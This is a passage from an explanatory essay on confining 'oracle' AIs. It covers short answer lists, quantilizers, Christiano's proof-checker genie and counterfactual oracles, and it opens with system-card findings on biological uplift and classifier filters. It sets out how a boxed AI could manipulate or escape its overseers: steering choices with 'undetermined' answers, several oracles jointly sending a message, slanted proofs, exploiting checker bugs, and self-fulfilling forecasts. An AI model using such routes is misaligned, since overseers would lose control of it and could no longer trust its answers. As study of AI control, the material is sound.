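This may be why developers have become more worried about skilled users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, concludes that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that intend harm. Anthropic treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model could not yet replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

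One of its tests used a beneficial task, protecting a crop from an imagined engineered disease. Six biologists each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease outscored all three teams that had one. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams produced them in 16 hours. Six teams are too few to establish how large the effect is, and the developer organised the test itself. Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams for its *System Card* (2026) on Mythos 5.1, released in September. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, although the graders could not reliably tell which teams had one.

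The September tests also found errors that could mislead an unskilled reader. The model offered optimistic plans and guessed at some figures, and users who knew how to challenge it caught more of the mistakes. The testers therefore relied on some of the expertise the model was supposed to supply. An oracle whose answers were always right would remove this obstacle for both careful researchers and attackers.

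Developers already withhold some answers, but they don't leave that decision entirely to the model. In Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, separate classifiers check for questions about biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a question in Anthropic's own apps, the question goes to a less capable model and the user is notified. Vetted researchers can apply for fuller access. This resembles the 2012 proposal, except that people choose the forbidden subjects beforehand and separate classifiers enforce the choice.

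Such a filter is only as good as its list of subjects. A request for a household generator might pass a filter designed for biology, and a filter broad enough to stop it would also stop a lot of ordinary engineering. Some dangerous answers get through anyway. In Zhang's study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty obtaining information with possible harmful uses, despite the safeguards. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-equipped state could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected model's biological abilities, for example by stealing the model. An oracle's owners would face the same problem, since a thief could ignore their rules about questions.

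### Why remedies for manipulation leave this danger

Limiting an oracle to short answers makes it harder to pass on a blueprint, which takes thousands of bits. It does far less to stop an answer from giving an attacker an idea or drawing attention to a weakness. Naming the worst of the 200 published faults takes fewer than eight bits, and an attacker can learn from a single "yes" that a cheap method exists. Patient readers could also assemble a longer answer from many short ones, unless the owners limited the number of questions.

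Rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer would not limit what it can reveal, because people still read its answers the rest of the time.

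## Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers

A long message gives an oracle more ways to influence its reader than a short one, because the oracle can build an argument and answer objections before the reader raises them. Some researchers have therefore proposed limiting how much an oracle can say, because they think the danger grows with the number of different answers it can give.

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered an oracle that could reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Such an oracle can't plead with anyone or describe a machine, but they pointed out that it could still steer research with a run of "undetermined" answers. Suppose the water board asks whether each of 20 repairs would work, and the oracle replies "undetermined" to all but the one it prefers. The engineers would probably fund that one. A false "yes" or "no" may come to light later,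 but nobody could show that "undetermined" was a lie, because outsiders can't tell which questions the oracle can't answer.

The information in short answers also adds up. One choice among three options carries about 1.6 bits, but 20 such answers can form about 3.5 billion different sequences, or nearly 32 bits.

### A list of answers and a reward that ends

Armstrong (2017) developed the idea into a full design in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, an early draft of his paper with O'Rourke. He first recasts manipulation as a cryptography problem. The oracle knows a secret key $K$ of $|K|$ bits, and an eavesdropper sees every answer the owner receives. If the eavesdropper learns the key, the oracle gets the highest possible reward. The key stands for whatever argument would persuade the owner to open the box, and the eavesdropper stands for the owner after hearing it. Nobody knows how to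 measure the power of an argument, but a key has a definite length, and an oracle limited to fewer bits than the key contains can't send it.

The owner therefore writes a list $L$ of permitted answers, and the oracle must return exactly one of them. The number of answers on the list, $|L|$, has to be far smaller than the number of possible keys:

$$|L| \ll 2^{|K|}.$$

The owner could instead allow any sufficiently short string of characters, but most such strings would be gibberish, whereas every answer on a list means something.

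The list limits which answers the oracle may give, and the reward defines the question. In this notation, the ranking reward from the earlier share-price example is $R = (|L| - r)/(|L| - 1)$ for a choice that finishes in place $r$. With 32 companies on the list, a choice that finishes third earns $29/31$, or about 0.94.

An owner who cares mostly about finding the winner could instead use the reward $1/r$, which gives only 0.33 for third place. This can change the oracle's answer. Suppose one company is certain to finish third, while another is equally likely to finish first or last. Under the ranking reward, the expected reward is 0.94 for naming the steady company and 0.5 for naming the risky one, so the oracle names the steady company. Under $1/r$, the expected rewards are 0.33 and about 0.52, so it names the risky company.

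The owner does not have to write the reward down. Armstrong points out that a skilled oracle could work out what the owner wants by predicting how they will grade each answer, so people could ask for things they can recognise but not define. However, such an oracle will choose the answer the owner will like best when grading, which may not be the one that serves them best.

The reward must also end with the episode, so that the oracle has no reason to send the key in instalments. Suppose an answer can safely carry five bits and the key is 20 bits long. Four answers could carry the whole key, but the oracle's reward for the first answer is settled before the fourth arrives. Using the first answer to send part of the key would make that answer less accurate without earning the oracle any more reward.

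In a comment on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post announcing the design, one reader asked why anyone should assume that an oracle cares only about the current episode. Armstrong replied that people choose the oracle's reward, so in theory they can define it to end with the episode and train the oracle on it. This is a good reply if the oracle pursues that reward, but training might leave it with some other goal.

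Another reader worried that oracles might coordinate without communicating. An oracle might reason that if it gives an answer that helps to free oracles, earlier oracles in the same position probably did so too, and one of them might already be free and about to release the rest. The reader had counterfactual oracles in mind, but an oracle limited to a short list of answers could reason the same way about sending its share of a longer message. Decision theorists still disagree about whether a rational agent should treat its own choice as evidence about what others have done.

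### Questions that suit a short list

In this design, people read the answer before they settle the reward, so the answer can change the result that the oracle is graded on. The best questions are therefore those whose results don't depend on the answer, such as next week's rainfall. Armstrong also allows a looser condition, which he calls "top answer preserving". A question meets it when

$$\arg\max_{o \in L} \mathbb{E}[R(o) \mid \varnothing] \;=\; \arg\max_{o \in L} \mathbb{E}[R(o) \mid o].$$

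The left side is the answer with the highest expected reward if the oracle says nothing ($\varnothing$). The right side is the answer with the highest expected reward when people hear that answer. Hearing the answer may change every expected reward, as long as the same answer still has the highest one.

One of Armstrong's simulations breaks this condition. He trained a small neural network to pick the most profitable of 14 companies, drawn at random from 26 companies named A to Z. Without the network's influence, A made an average profit of 23, B 22, C 21, and so on down the alphabet. In one version, naming a company also changed its profit, adding 10 for A, C, E and so on, and subtracting 10 for the rest.

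Suppose A is missing from the list, but B, C, E, G and I are on it. If the network gives no answer, B does best. If it answers B, B's profit falls to about 12 and the answer is wrong. If it answers C, C's profit rises to about 31 and the answer is right. Answering E, G or I would almost certainly be right for the same reason. An oracle could therefore choose among four answers with almost no loss of accuracy, and in the earlier model manipulation was most attractive when it did not reduce accuracy.

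Funding decisions raise a similar difficulty. If an owner asks the oracle which of a thousand research projects will succeed and funds its choice, the money itself will usually help that project do better. Funding only that project would leave nothing to compare it with. Armstrong suggests also funding a second project, picked at random from the thousand, and rewarding the oracle if its choice does better than the random one, by whatever standard people choose.

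On average, this comparison gives the oracle the same incentive as the ranking reward, but the owner pays for two projects instead of a thousand. If the oracle's choice would rank $r$th among all $|L|$ projects, then $|L| - r$ of the other $|L| - 1$ would do worse, so a random rival loses with probability $(|L| - r)/(|L| - 1)$, which is exactly the ranking reward. The judges should not know which project the oracle chose, because they might favour it.

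A research project may take years, however, and the episode has to stay open until people have judged the result. The owner acts on the answer during that time, and any benefit the oracle gets from those actions still counts within the episode. An oracle asked about next week's share prices has much less time to benefit from its answer.

### How much five bits can carry

A choice among 32 answers carries five bits. Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) estimated that ordinary literary English carries only about one bit per letter, compared with about 4.8 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely. A letter carries less information when it is easier to predict, so Shannon asked people to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and told them when they were wrong. When they knew the previous 100 letters, they guessed the next one correctly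 on the first attempt 80 times out of 100.

If English prose carries about one bit per character, a page of 2,000 characters carries about 2,000 bits, and a five-bit answer carries about as much as five letters of prose. An oracle would need to give 400 such answers to match one page. Even the sentence "The pumps broke down on 18 days last year" carries about 40 bits.

Comparing the number of bits shows how much less an oracle can say when it is limited to a list, but not how much harm its answers could do. If the owner put "connect the oracle to the pumps" on the list, even two possible answers could be enough to free it.

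The comparison with a secret key also relies on Armstrong's assumption that the eavesdropper must be almost certain of the key and that a poor guess is useless. An eavesdropper who knows five bits of a six-bit key has only two possibilities left and would guess correctly half the time. Persuasion may be similar, since a fragment of a good argument may convince some readers.

An oracle can influence readers slightly with only a few bits. In the earlier example of the ten-finding report, the best of 1,024 summaries raised the chance of a vote to connect the oracle from 30 to about 46 per cent, and the best of 32 would raise it to about 40 per cent. Cutting the choice from 1,024 summaries to 32 halves the number of bits, from ten to five, but removes only a little over a third of the gain. A short list therefore protects readers much better against a long argument than against a slight push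 in a direction they might have taken anyway.

Nobody knows how long a dangerous message has to be. Armstrong notes that it could be very short if the box has a flaw that an answer can exploit, or very long if the oracle has to convince a large group of sceptical outsiders who each have a veto. Owners can therefore reduce the risk by requiring more people to agree before anyone acts, as well as by shortening the list.

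### Two safe lists can make an unsafe one

Because the safe length is unknown, a cautious owner may choose a list too short for the question. Suppose the water board wants to know which of 1,024 valves is leaking, a ten-bit question, but will accept only five bits from any one oracle. It could divide the valves into 32 districts of 32 valves each, then ask one oracle for the district and another for the valve within it.

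This arrangement may be unsafe if the board waits for both answers before it digs. The board then reads one of $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ possible pairs of answers, which can carry ten bits. A dangerous message of eight bits would be too long for either oracle alone but short enough for the two together. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that each oracle could deliver part of the message, and that both would benefit because the board hasn't yet settled either reward.

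The oracles can do this without communicating. Armstrong's draft uses the example of two oracles that each give one digit of a door's number. If the second oracle saw that a few more bits would complete the message, it would supply them. The first oracle would expect this and give an answer that left only those bits to supply. Each oracle chooses the answer that earns it the most reward, given what it expects the other to do.

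The remedy is to settle the first oracle's reward before asking the second question. In Armstrong's example, a person goes through one of ten doors, finds a sign confirming the choice, and rewards the first oracle before asking about the next ten doors. The water board could do the same by checking the flow meter for the district that the first oracle named. The first oracle would then gain nothing by sending part of a message, and the second could not send a whole message alone.

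This works only when people can divide a question into parts and check each part separately. A meter can confirm that a district has a leak. But if a company asked which of 1,024 molecules would make the best drug, it might have to test all of them to confirm that the best one was among the first 32.

Asking in sequence also means that the length of the list no longer limits how much the board reads in total. The board still reads ten bits here, but it could read a thousand by asking enough questions. The owner's safety therefore depends on each oracle's indifference to what happens after its own episode. If that indifference failed, a long sequence of short answers could be as dangerous as one long answer.

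### Who writes the list

The number of bits is a fair measure of the oracle's freedom only if someone else writes the list. Suppose the board's engineers write 32 repair plans of twenty pages each, and the oracle picks one. The board then reads twenty pages, but the oracle has contributed only five bits. If the oracle had drafted the plans itself, it could have put the same slanted passage in all 32, and limiting its choice would have achieved almost nothing. An owner who is short of ideas will be tempted to let a capable AI draft the options, and would then need to know that this AI was independent of the oracle.

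The right answer may also be missing from the list. The ranking reward compares the answers only with one another, so an oracle that picks the best of 32 bad plans still earns the full reward of 1. If the engineers list only plans for new pumps, even an honest oracle cannot recommend the cheap repair of the old ones. The people who write the list therefore have much of the influence that the design takes away from the oracle.

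Adding "none of these" would help only if the owner could grade it. Otherwise it would become another "undetermined", which the oracle could choose whenever it wanted to push the board towards something else. One solution is to reward the oracle according to how much its chosen plan cuts leakage, in percentage terms, and to give "none of these" a fixed reward equal to that for a 10 per cent cut. An oracle that maximised this reward would choose "none of these" only when it expected every plan on the list to cut leakage by less than 10 per cent.

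### Sampling from ordinary answers

For many questions, nobody could write down all the sensible answers. A quantilizer replaces the list with a probability distribution over ordinary answers and makes a limited effort to find a good one. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk, proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the method.

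The designer starts with a distribution $\gamma$ over answers, which might give each answer the probability that a human expert would write it. The system ranks the answers by expected reward, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and samples an answer from that fraction. With $q = 1$ it imitates the experts, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero it gets closer to always returning the highest-scoring answer.

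Keeping only the top fraction makes the remaining answers more likely, but never by more than a factor of $1/q$. If $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer gives answer $a$, and $c(a)$ is the harm that the answer would do, with no harm counting as zero, then

$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q} \quad \text{and so} \quad \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times what ordinary answers would cause. In MIRI's examples, the limit is 10 times the ordinary harm for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. This limit holds for any kind of harm, so the designer doesn't need to know which answers are harmful.

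Suppose one expert answer in a million would accidentally persuade the water board to connect the oracle to the pumps, and a badly designed reward ranks those answers highest. A system that maximised the reward would give one of them every time. A 0.01-quantilizer would do so with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per question. Over a thousand questions, the chance of at least one such answer would be up to about 10 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent for the experts.

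A short list gives the same guarantee if the owner fills it by drawing answers at random from what experts would write. With 32 answers, the chance that the list includes a harmful one is at most 32 times the chance that a single draw is harmful, so even an oracle that always picks the worst answer can't give a harmful one more often than that. A quantilizer with $q = 1/32$ has the same limit. Each extra bit of choice therefore at most doubles the expected harm.

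Quantilizers also have the problem of combined answers. MIRI reports that they behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose the harm comes only from a particular pair of answers, neither of which is dangerous alone. Two separate draws with $q = 1/32$ can make that pair $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ times as likely as it would be from the experts. The designer could restore the limit of 32 by ranking whole pairs and sampling from the top 1/32 of them. Doing the same for a long series of questions would leave the system only five bits of choice across all its answers.

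Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the designer's reward may miss large harms but can miss only limited benefits. If the reward may miss unlimited benefits but only limited harms, either imitating people or maximising the reward gives a better guarantee. Manipulation by an oracle fits the first case, since the danger is a large harm that the reward leaves out.

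Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple tasks, using recorded human play as the ordinary behaviour and deliberately flawed rewards. One task was a pinball game in which a player could run up a huge score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than the reward-maximising systems on all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer ($q = 0.01$) did much better than plain imitation at making a simulated robot hop, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball and at driving a car up a hill. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, and that guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, which a trained system only approximates.

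Training a modern AI system to be a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a commenter in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. A designer could avoid special training by drawing 100 answers from a language model that imitates human writing and returning the one with the highest expected reward. By the same argument as for the random list, this limits the harm to 100 times the ordinary level. But the limit depends on how accurately the model imitates ordinary answers, and somebody still has to supply a way to rank them.

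The guarantee is weakest for questions that almost no human could answer. If only one expert in a billion would give the correct answer, a quantilizer would need $q$ to be around one in a billion to have a good chance of finding it. The limit on harm would then be a billion times the ordinary level. If one ordinary answer in a million is harmful, that limit is above 100% and gives no protection.

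## Having a program check the answer before anyone reads it

A list of permitted answers leaves out anything its writers failed to think of. A different proposal lets the oracle write an answer of any length, but a simple program has to check it before a person sees it. This works for problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. Confirming that 89 times 97 is 8,633 takes a few seconds, but finding those two factors by hand takes much longer.

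A more practical example is a weekly schedule for the city's pumps that keeps every reservoir between its limits and stays within an electricity budget. A program can test a proposed schedule against each of these limits, even if no engineer could have found that schedule. Computer scientists call finding such a schedule a constraint satisfaction problem, because the solution has to meet a fixed set of testable conditions.

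Paul Christiano, later a well-known AI alignment researcher, worked this idea out step by step in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). He imagines a hostile genie, far cleverer than all human scientists together, trapped in a bottle. Like an oracle, it can only send messages. Its owner controls a filter on the bottle's mouth and can afterwards either destroy the genie or release it into a world where it cannot affect people. The genie cares more about being released than about harming anyone, and the owner can conjure a new genie for every question.

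The AI version is a system whose goal is to have its reward button pressed before its punishment button. After each run, the owner destroys the system and presses one of the buttons.

### From a checked answer to one bit

The obvious filter passes on any valid solution and blocks everything else. Christiano's example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture in mathematics. The filter would be a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from the steps before it.

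But a statement usually has many valid proofs, and the oracle decides which one people read. It might choose a proof that makes readers eager to give it more computing power, or one that carries a hidden message. The companion post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, treats a problem with a single correct answer as the safe case, because an AI that can choose among several solutions can influence people through its choice.

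Christiano's next filter reports only whether the oracle supplied a valid proof. It accepts messages for a fixed period, such as ten minutes, and always reports at the end of it, so that the oracle can't send information by answering early or late.

Because the filter reports "yes" only after checking a proof, the oracle also can't falsely claim to have one. It can lie only by withholding a proof it could have given, and the owner then presses the punishment button. The owner also punishes an oracle that honestly finds nothing. This keeps the incentive simple, and an oracle without a proof can't change the report.

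### Rebuilding the proof from yes-or-no reports

Knowing that a proof exists is less useful than having it, but the owner can recover the proof by asking enough questions, each to a new run of the system. Suppose the shortest proof the oracle can find is 01101. The owner first asks for a proof of length one, then two, three and four, and the filter reports "no" each time. At length five it reports "yes". The owner then asks for a five-bit proof that begins with 0 (yes), 00 (no, so the second bit is 1), 010 (no), 0110 (yes) and 01100 (no). The owner now has the whole proof after ten questions, or two per bit.

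The same method would recover a one-page, 16,000-bit proof in about 32,000 questions. That is slow, but trying every string of even 100 bits would take more than $10^{30}$ checks.

Christiano also describes a much faster method that would need about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long. The owner first finds the length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, which takes 40 questions because $2^{40}$ is slightly more than a trillion. The owner then adds random conditions to the problem, each of which about half of all possible proofs meet. If $N$ valid proofs exist, about $N/2^k$ of them meet all $k$ conditions, so ten conditions would reduce 1,024 proofs to about one. The owner uses another 40 questions to find the right number of conditions, again by halving. Finally, the owner runs the oracle once more and sends its entire proof through the filter, which is safe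 if only one proof can pass.

Both methods aim to leave the oracle no choice except whether to be correct, by not letting it select which proof is returned. The slow method returns the shortest proof the oracle can find, or the alphabetically first if several are equally short. The fast method returns a proof picked at random.

This doesn't help if nearly all solutions are harmful, as Christiano acknowledges with the example of cancer cures that also wipe out humanity. If almost every schedule within the electricity budget would overheat the old pump motors, and nobody had listed motor temperature as a condition, the procedure would probably return one that overheats them.

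### Separate runs that act together

Readers of the post objected that the runs might cooperate without communicating. One cited timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though its choice also determined the choices of everyone who reasons as it does. This resembles the concern about oracles that each give a short part of a longer message.

Suppose, for example, that 32 valid proofs differ only in their last five bits. Honest runs would always produce the one that ends in 00000. To steer the owner to the one that ends in 10110, three runs would have to falsely answer "no", one for each 1 in the string. Each false "no" gives the runs one bit of choice and gets one of them punished.

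The fast method is easier to exploit. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ valid proofs and the owner is searching for the right number of conditions between 0 and 128. The first question uses 64 conditions, which about $2^{36}$ proofs would meet. If the oracle falsely fails that run, the search can go no higher than 63 conditions, and in the last run the oracle can choose among about $2^{37}$ proofs, which lets it convey about 37 bits.

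Christiano replied that the runs could talk freely, since he wasn't relying on keeping them apart. He argued that each run cares about its own reward and the others can't offer anything to make up for losing it, so each should hand over its proof. Similarly, a system that wanted paperclips would not give up ten of them just because another system valued human lives.

Another reader suggested a bargain in which the runs free an AI that serves a mixture of all their goals, so that each gets something. Christiano agreed that this would defeat the scheme if it were possible, but said the owner needs a system that values the reward now above control of the world later, such as one that cares only about which button somebody presses first. One reader thought that keeping any goal stable while an AI rewrites itself might be the hardest part of the problem, and Christiano replied that a simple goal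 should be easier to preserve than human values.

He later gave up the scheme, pointing readers to remarks by two other forum members, Wei Dai and cousin_it. Wei Dai pointed out that the runs might commit to cooperating before they know whether they will be winners or losers. Suppose that honest behaviour would earn a reward for 40 of 80 runs. If ten of those 40 failed on purpose, and this freed an AI that later rewarded all 80, the chance of a reward for a run that did not yet know its question would rise from a half to certainty. A run that cared only about the first button pressed would still refuse, because its chance would fall from 40 in 80 to 30 in 80.

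But that refusal is hard to guarantee. cousin_it remarks that an AI that considers a very wide range of possible worlds outside its box might do strange things, such as conspiring with AIs it has only inferred to exist, or acting just when its owners are about to shut it off. Christiano's own example is an AI that declines a reward because it fears that it is a simulation and that the real button gets pressed only if the simulated AI holds back.

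Christiano also saw that the same reasoning would require a rational AI to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to leave alone an open box containing a thousand. Taking both boxes gets you a thousand dollars more whatever the predictor has done, yet people who take only the closed box end up richer. Christiano does not accept that a rational AI must take both, so he could not assume that each run would hand over its proof merely because doing so led to a better outcome for it whatever the other runs did. Nobody had a way to prove how a rational agent would behave, and his final verdict was "This scheme doesn't work at all."

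The argument about the oracle's motives failed, but the proof checker works regardless of those motives, because a proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it or why. People could still use a checker to catch a hostile system's errors, though they would have to accept that the system may have chosen which correct answer they got.

### Whether the checker itself can be trusted

Some readers doubted that any filter could withstand a superintelligent opponent. One cited Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Others pointed out that the theorem limits programs that search for proofs. A checker only has to test each step of a finished proof and reject the proof if a step doesn't follow.

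Ordinary programming errors are a better reason for doubt. One reader first guessed that good software has about one error per million lines, then corrected this to one per 10,000. At the corrected rate, a 1,000-line checker would have a nearly 10 per cent chance of containing at least one error, compared with 0.1 per cent at the first rate. Most errors would be harmless, but a hostile oracle would look for the harmful ones.

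Sarma and Hay explain how much the reliability of such a check depends on the kind of program. Computer algebra software combines many separate algorithms behind one interface, and they don't always work together correctly. Such a program gives $x^{n+1}/(n+1)$ as the integral of $x^n$, but this is undefined when $n = -1$, where the correct answer is the logarithm of $x$. Another program simplified a fraction before solving an equation and so returned a solution at which the original fraction was undefined. Sarma and Hay warn that a more general AI could exploit such flaws to manipulate its user.

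Theorem provers build every step from a fixed set of axioms, and separate checkers can confirm the results. Sarma and Hay propose combining theorem provers with computer algebra systems, and think the safest way is to rebuild computer algebra inside a theorem prover. That would mean redoing work that took many hundreds of person-years. They also suggest marking each proof step that relied on computer algebra, and putting more trust in a result that two independently built systems confirm. Their analysis covers only mathematics.

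### Machine-written proofs in 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model, with versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts formed 372 families of related results and came from a test on roughly 4,000 problems.

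About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, so well over 200 did not. The 719 excludes three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error the day after releasing them. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

One result comes close to the example Christiano chose in 2010. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page manuscript which proves that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros in only a narrowing sliver of that region. The result has a Lean proof, and its formal statement is nine lines long and takes its definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library. To know what the computer has certified, a mathematician needs to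 read those nine lines and trust the library and the checker.

Other results are much further from that standard. Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers is whether an algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page manuscript argues that none can, but it relies on two other new results from the same release. Nobody had confirmed those results when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the announcement.

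A Lean proof certifies that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement expresses what people meant. Suppose someone wants a proof that a controller never lets a reservoir overflow, but the formal version covers only days on which rainfall is both above and below ten millimetres. There are no such days, so the statement is true and easy to prove, and the checker accepts the proof even if the controller would let the reservoir overflow. Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the October release matched the original problems.

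The risk is greater when the same system writes both the statement and the proof. For the earlier results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with a model, which then wrote the Lean proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a reader could check the translation by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages, but also that OpenAI had labelled the work "agent-reviewed". If the oracle might be hostile, people would have to write the formal statement themselves before asking for a proof, just as they would have to write the list of permitted answers.

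The checker also doesn't verify anything written in ordinary language, including the explanation of why a result matters and what to try next. An oracle could use selective framing there as freely as in any other report. If people saw only what a program had verified, they would get the formal statement, its assumptions and confirmation that it passed the check.

Mathematicians would lose a lot under that rule. One reader of Christiano's post explained that a proof of a major conjecture usually reveals deeper structures as well as settling the question. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, brought great progress on a broader conjecture about elliptic curves. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) likewise separates checking a proof from understanding the ideas that make it work. To get that understanding, people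 have to read something the oracle wrote.

Manuscripts without a Lean version need expert readers even to establish that they are correct. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), when it published a model's attempts at ten research problems in February. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts later found an error in a proof OpenAI had been confident about. Relying on experts brings back the danger the filter was supposed to remove, because they have to study the oracle's own words closely.

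People can check a formal proof without knowing how the system produced it. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland regards OpenAI's claim that most results came from one agent and one prompt as unverified until the company releases the model. Anyone can run the checker on the Lean proofs whether or not that claim is true.

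Writing formal proofs is also getting easier. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the company says its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and 17 more to write and check it in Lean. In November, a start-up's agents finished translating the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean, as Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. That is about 2,100 lines per page, so few people will ever read the translation, although later proofs will rely on its definitions.

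### Questions that no program can check

Checking by program will become more useful as formal proofs become easier to produce, both in mathematics and in the parts of engineering and software where people can state exactly what they want. Most questions can't be stated that exactly. A program can't test whether a plan for the water shortage is wise, because "wise" has no agreed formal definition. It can check that a pump schedule satisfies a model of the network, but not that the model describes the real pipes. It can confirm a week's rainfall forecast only after the week is over.

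Christiano included scientific theories among the problems a filter could handle, since a program can test whether a theory accounts for recorded evidence. But many theories can fit the same evidence and predict different results for the next experiment, and the filter would accept all of them.

The hardest case is the one Christiano most wanted to solve. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* describes asking a confined AI to design a safe successor, with an automatic test that lets only a provably safe design out of the box. One reader thought people were very unlikely to be able to verify a finished mind from a hostile superintelligence before they could build a safe one directly. Christiano replied that the superintelligence could write the proof, so people would need only a formal language for defining "safe". He conceded that this might be just as hard as the original problem.

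Another reader proposed that the AI write a textbook on building safe AI, with exercises, so that people could understand the subject and do the work themselves. Christiano thought a textbook was far too powerful a channel, even if several generations of researchers each rewrote it for the next. He argued that a textbook that could take over one reader's mind could also make that reader write an equally destructive one for the next.

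## Counterfactual oracles, rewarded only for answers nobody reads

Lists and filters restrict what an oracle can tell people. The counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed alongside the short list, may give answers of any length but is rewarded only for those that nobody reads. An oracle that maximised this reward would have no motive to influence its readers, because nothing they did could raise its score. The design is meant mainly for forecasts, which can change the events they describe.

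### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose investors ask an oracle what a company's shares, now worth $40, will cost in a week. In an example from *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks*, the oracle answers zero. If enough people trust it, the company soon goes bankrupt, the forecast is right, and the oracle receives its full reward. This is a self-confirming prediction, one that comes true because people act on it. A forecast can also make itself wrong. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, point out that traders will take the oracle's answer into account, which may make it wrong even if it would have been right had nobody heard it.

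The oracle could prefer to forecast zero purely to reduce its error. Suppose its reward falls with the square of its error, and that the price would otherwise average $40 next week with a standard deviation of $5. The best honest forecast is $40, with an expected squared error of 25. A forecast of zero that was certain to ruin the company would have no error. But if people ignored that forecast, its expected squared error would be 1,625, so the oracle would gain from it only if the chance of ruin was above about 98.5 per cent. A chance that high is unlikely for a healthy company but less so for a bank, which can fail simply because its customers expect it to.

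Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work through such a case. A newspaper's AI publishes the chance of a run on a bank, and readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example, a published chance of 10, 60 or 90 per cent becomes the true chance once people have read it, which makes each of these numbers a fixed point. Economists studied such fixed points long before anyone proposed an oracle AI. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, credits three economists with proving, in two 1954 papers, that a public prediction can remain correct after it is announced.

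### Why ordinary scoring fails

People usually encourage honest forecasts with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they truly expect. These rules were designed for events that the forecaster can't influence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper and that most later work also relies on it.

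The bank shows what happens when the assumption fails. One common proper rule is the quadratic score. If the newspaper publishes a chance $p$ and the true chance after publication is $q$, the AI's expected score is

$$2\,[\,pq + (1-p)(1-q)\,] - p^2 - (1-p)^2.$$

With the reaction of readers that Oesterheld and colleagues assume, this gives:

| Published chance of a run | True chance after people read it | Expected score |
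|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The AI scores equally well by publishing 10 per cent or 90 per cent, although the bank would probably survive a forecast of 10 and probably collapse after a forecast of 90. It scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which slightly overstates the risk but makes a collapse nearly certain. The quadratic score favours outcomes that are easy to predict, and a nearly certain collapse is easier to predict than a doubtful survival.

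Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if people's reactions vary smoothly and in a sufficiently random way, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never a fixed point, unless it is an extreme one such as 0 or 100 per cent. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common. When there were only two outcomes and the forecast had limited influence, they could design scoring rules that brought the highest-scoring forecast as close as they liked to a fixed point. They proved that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events, and added audits to the model to find rules that don't.

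### Grading only the hidden answers

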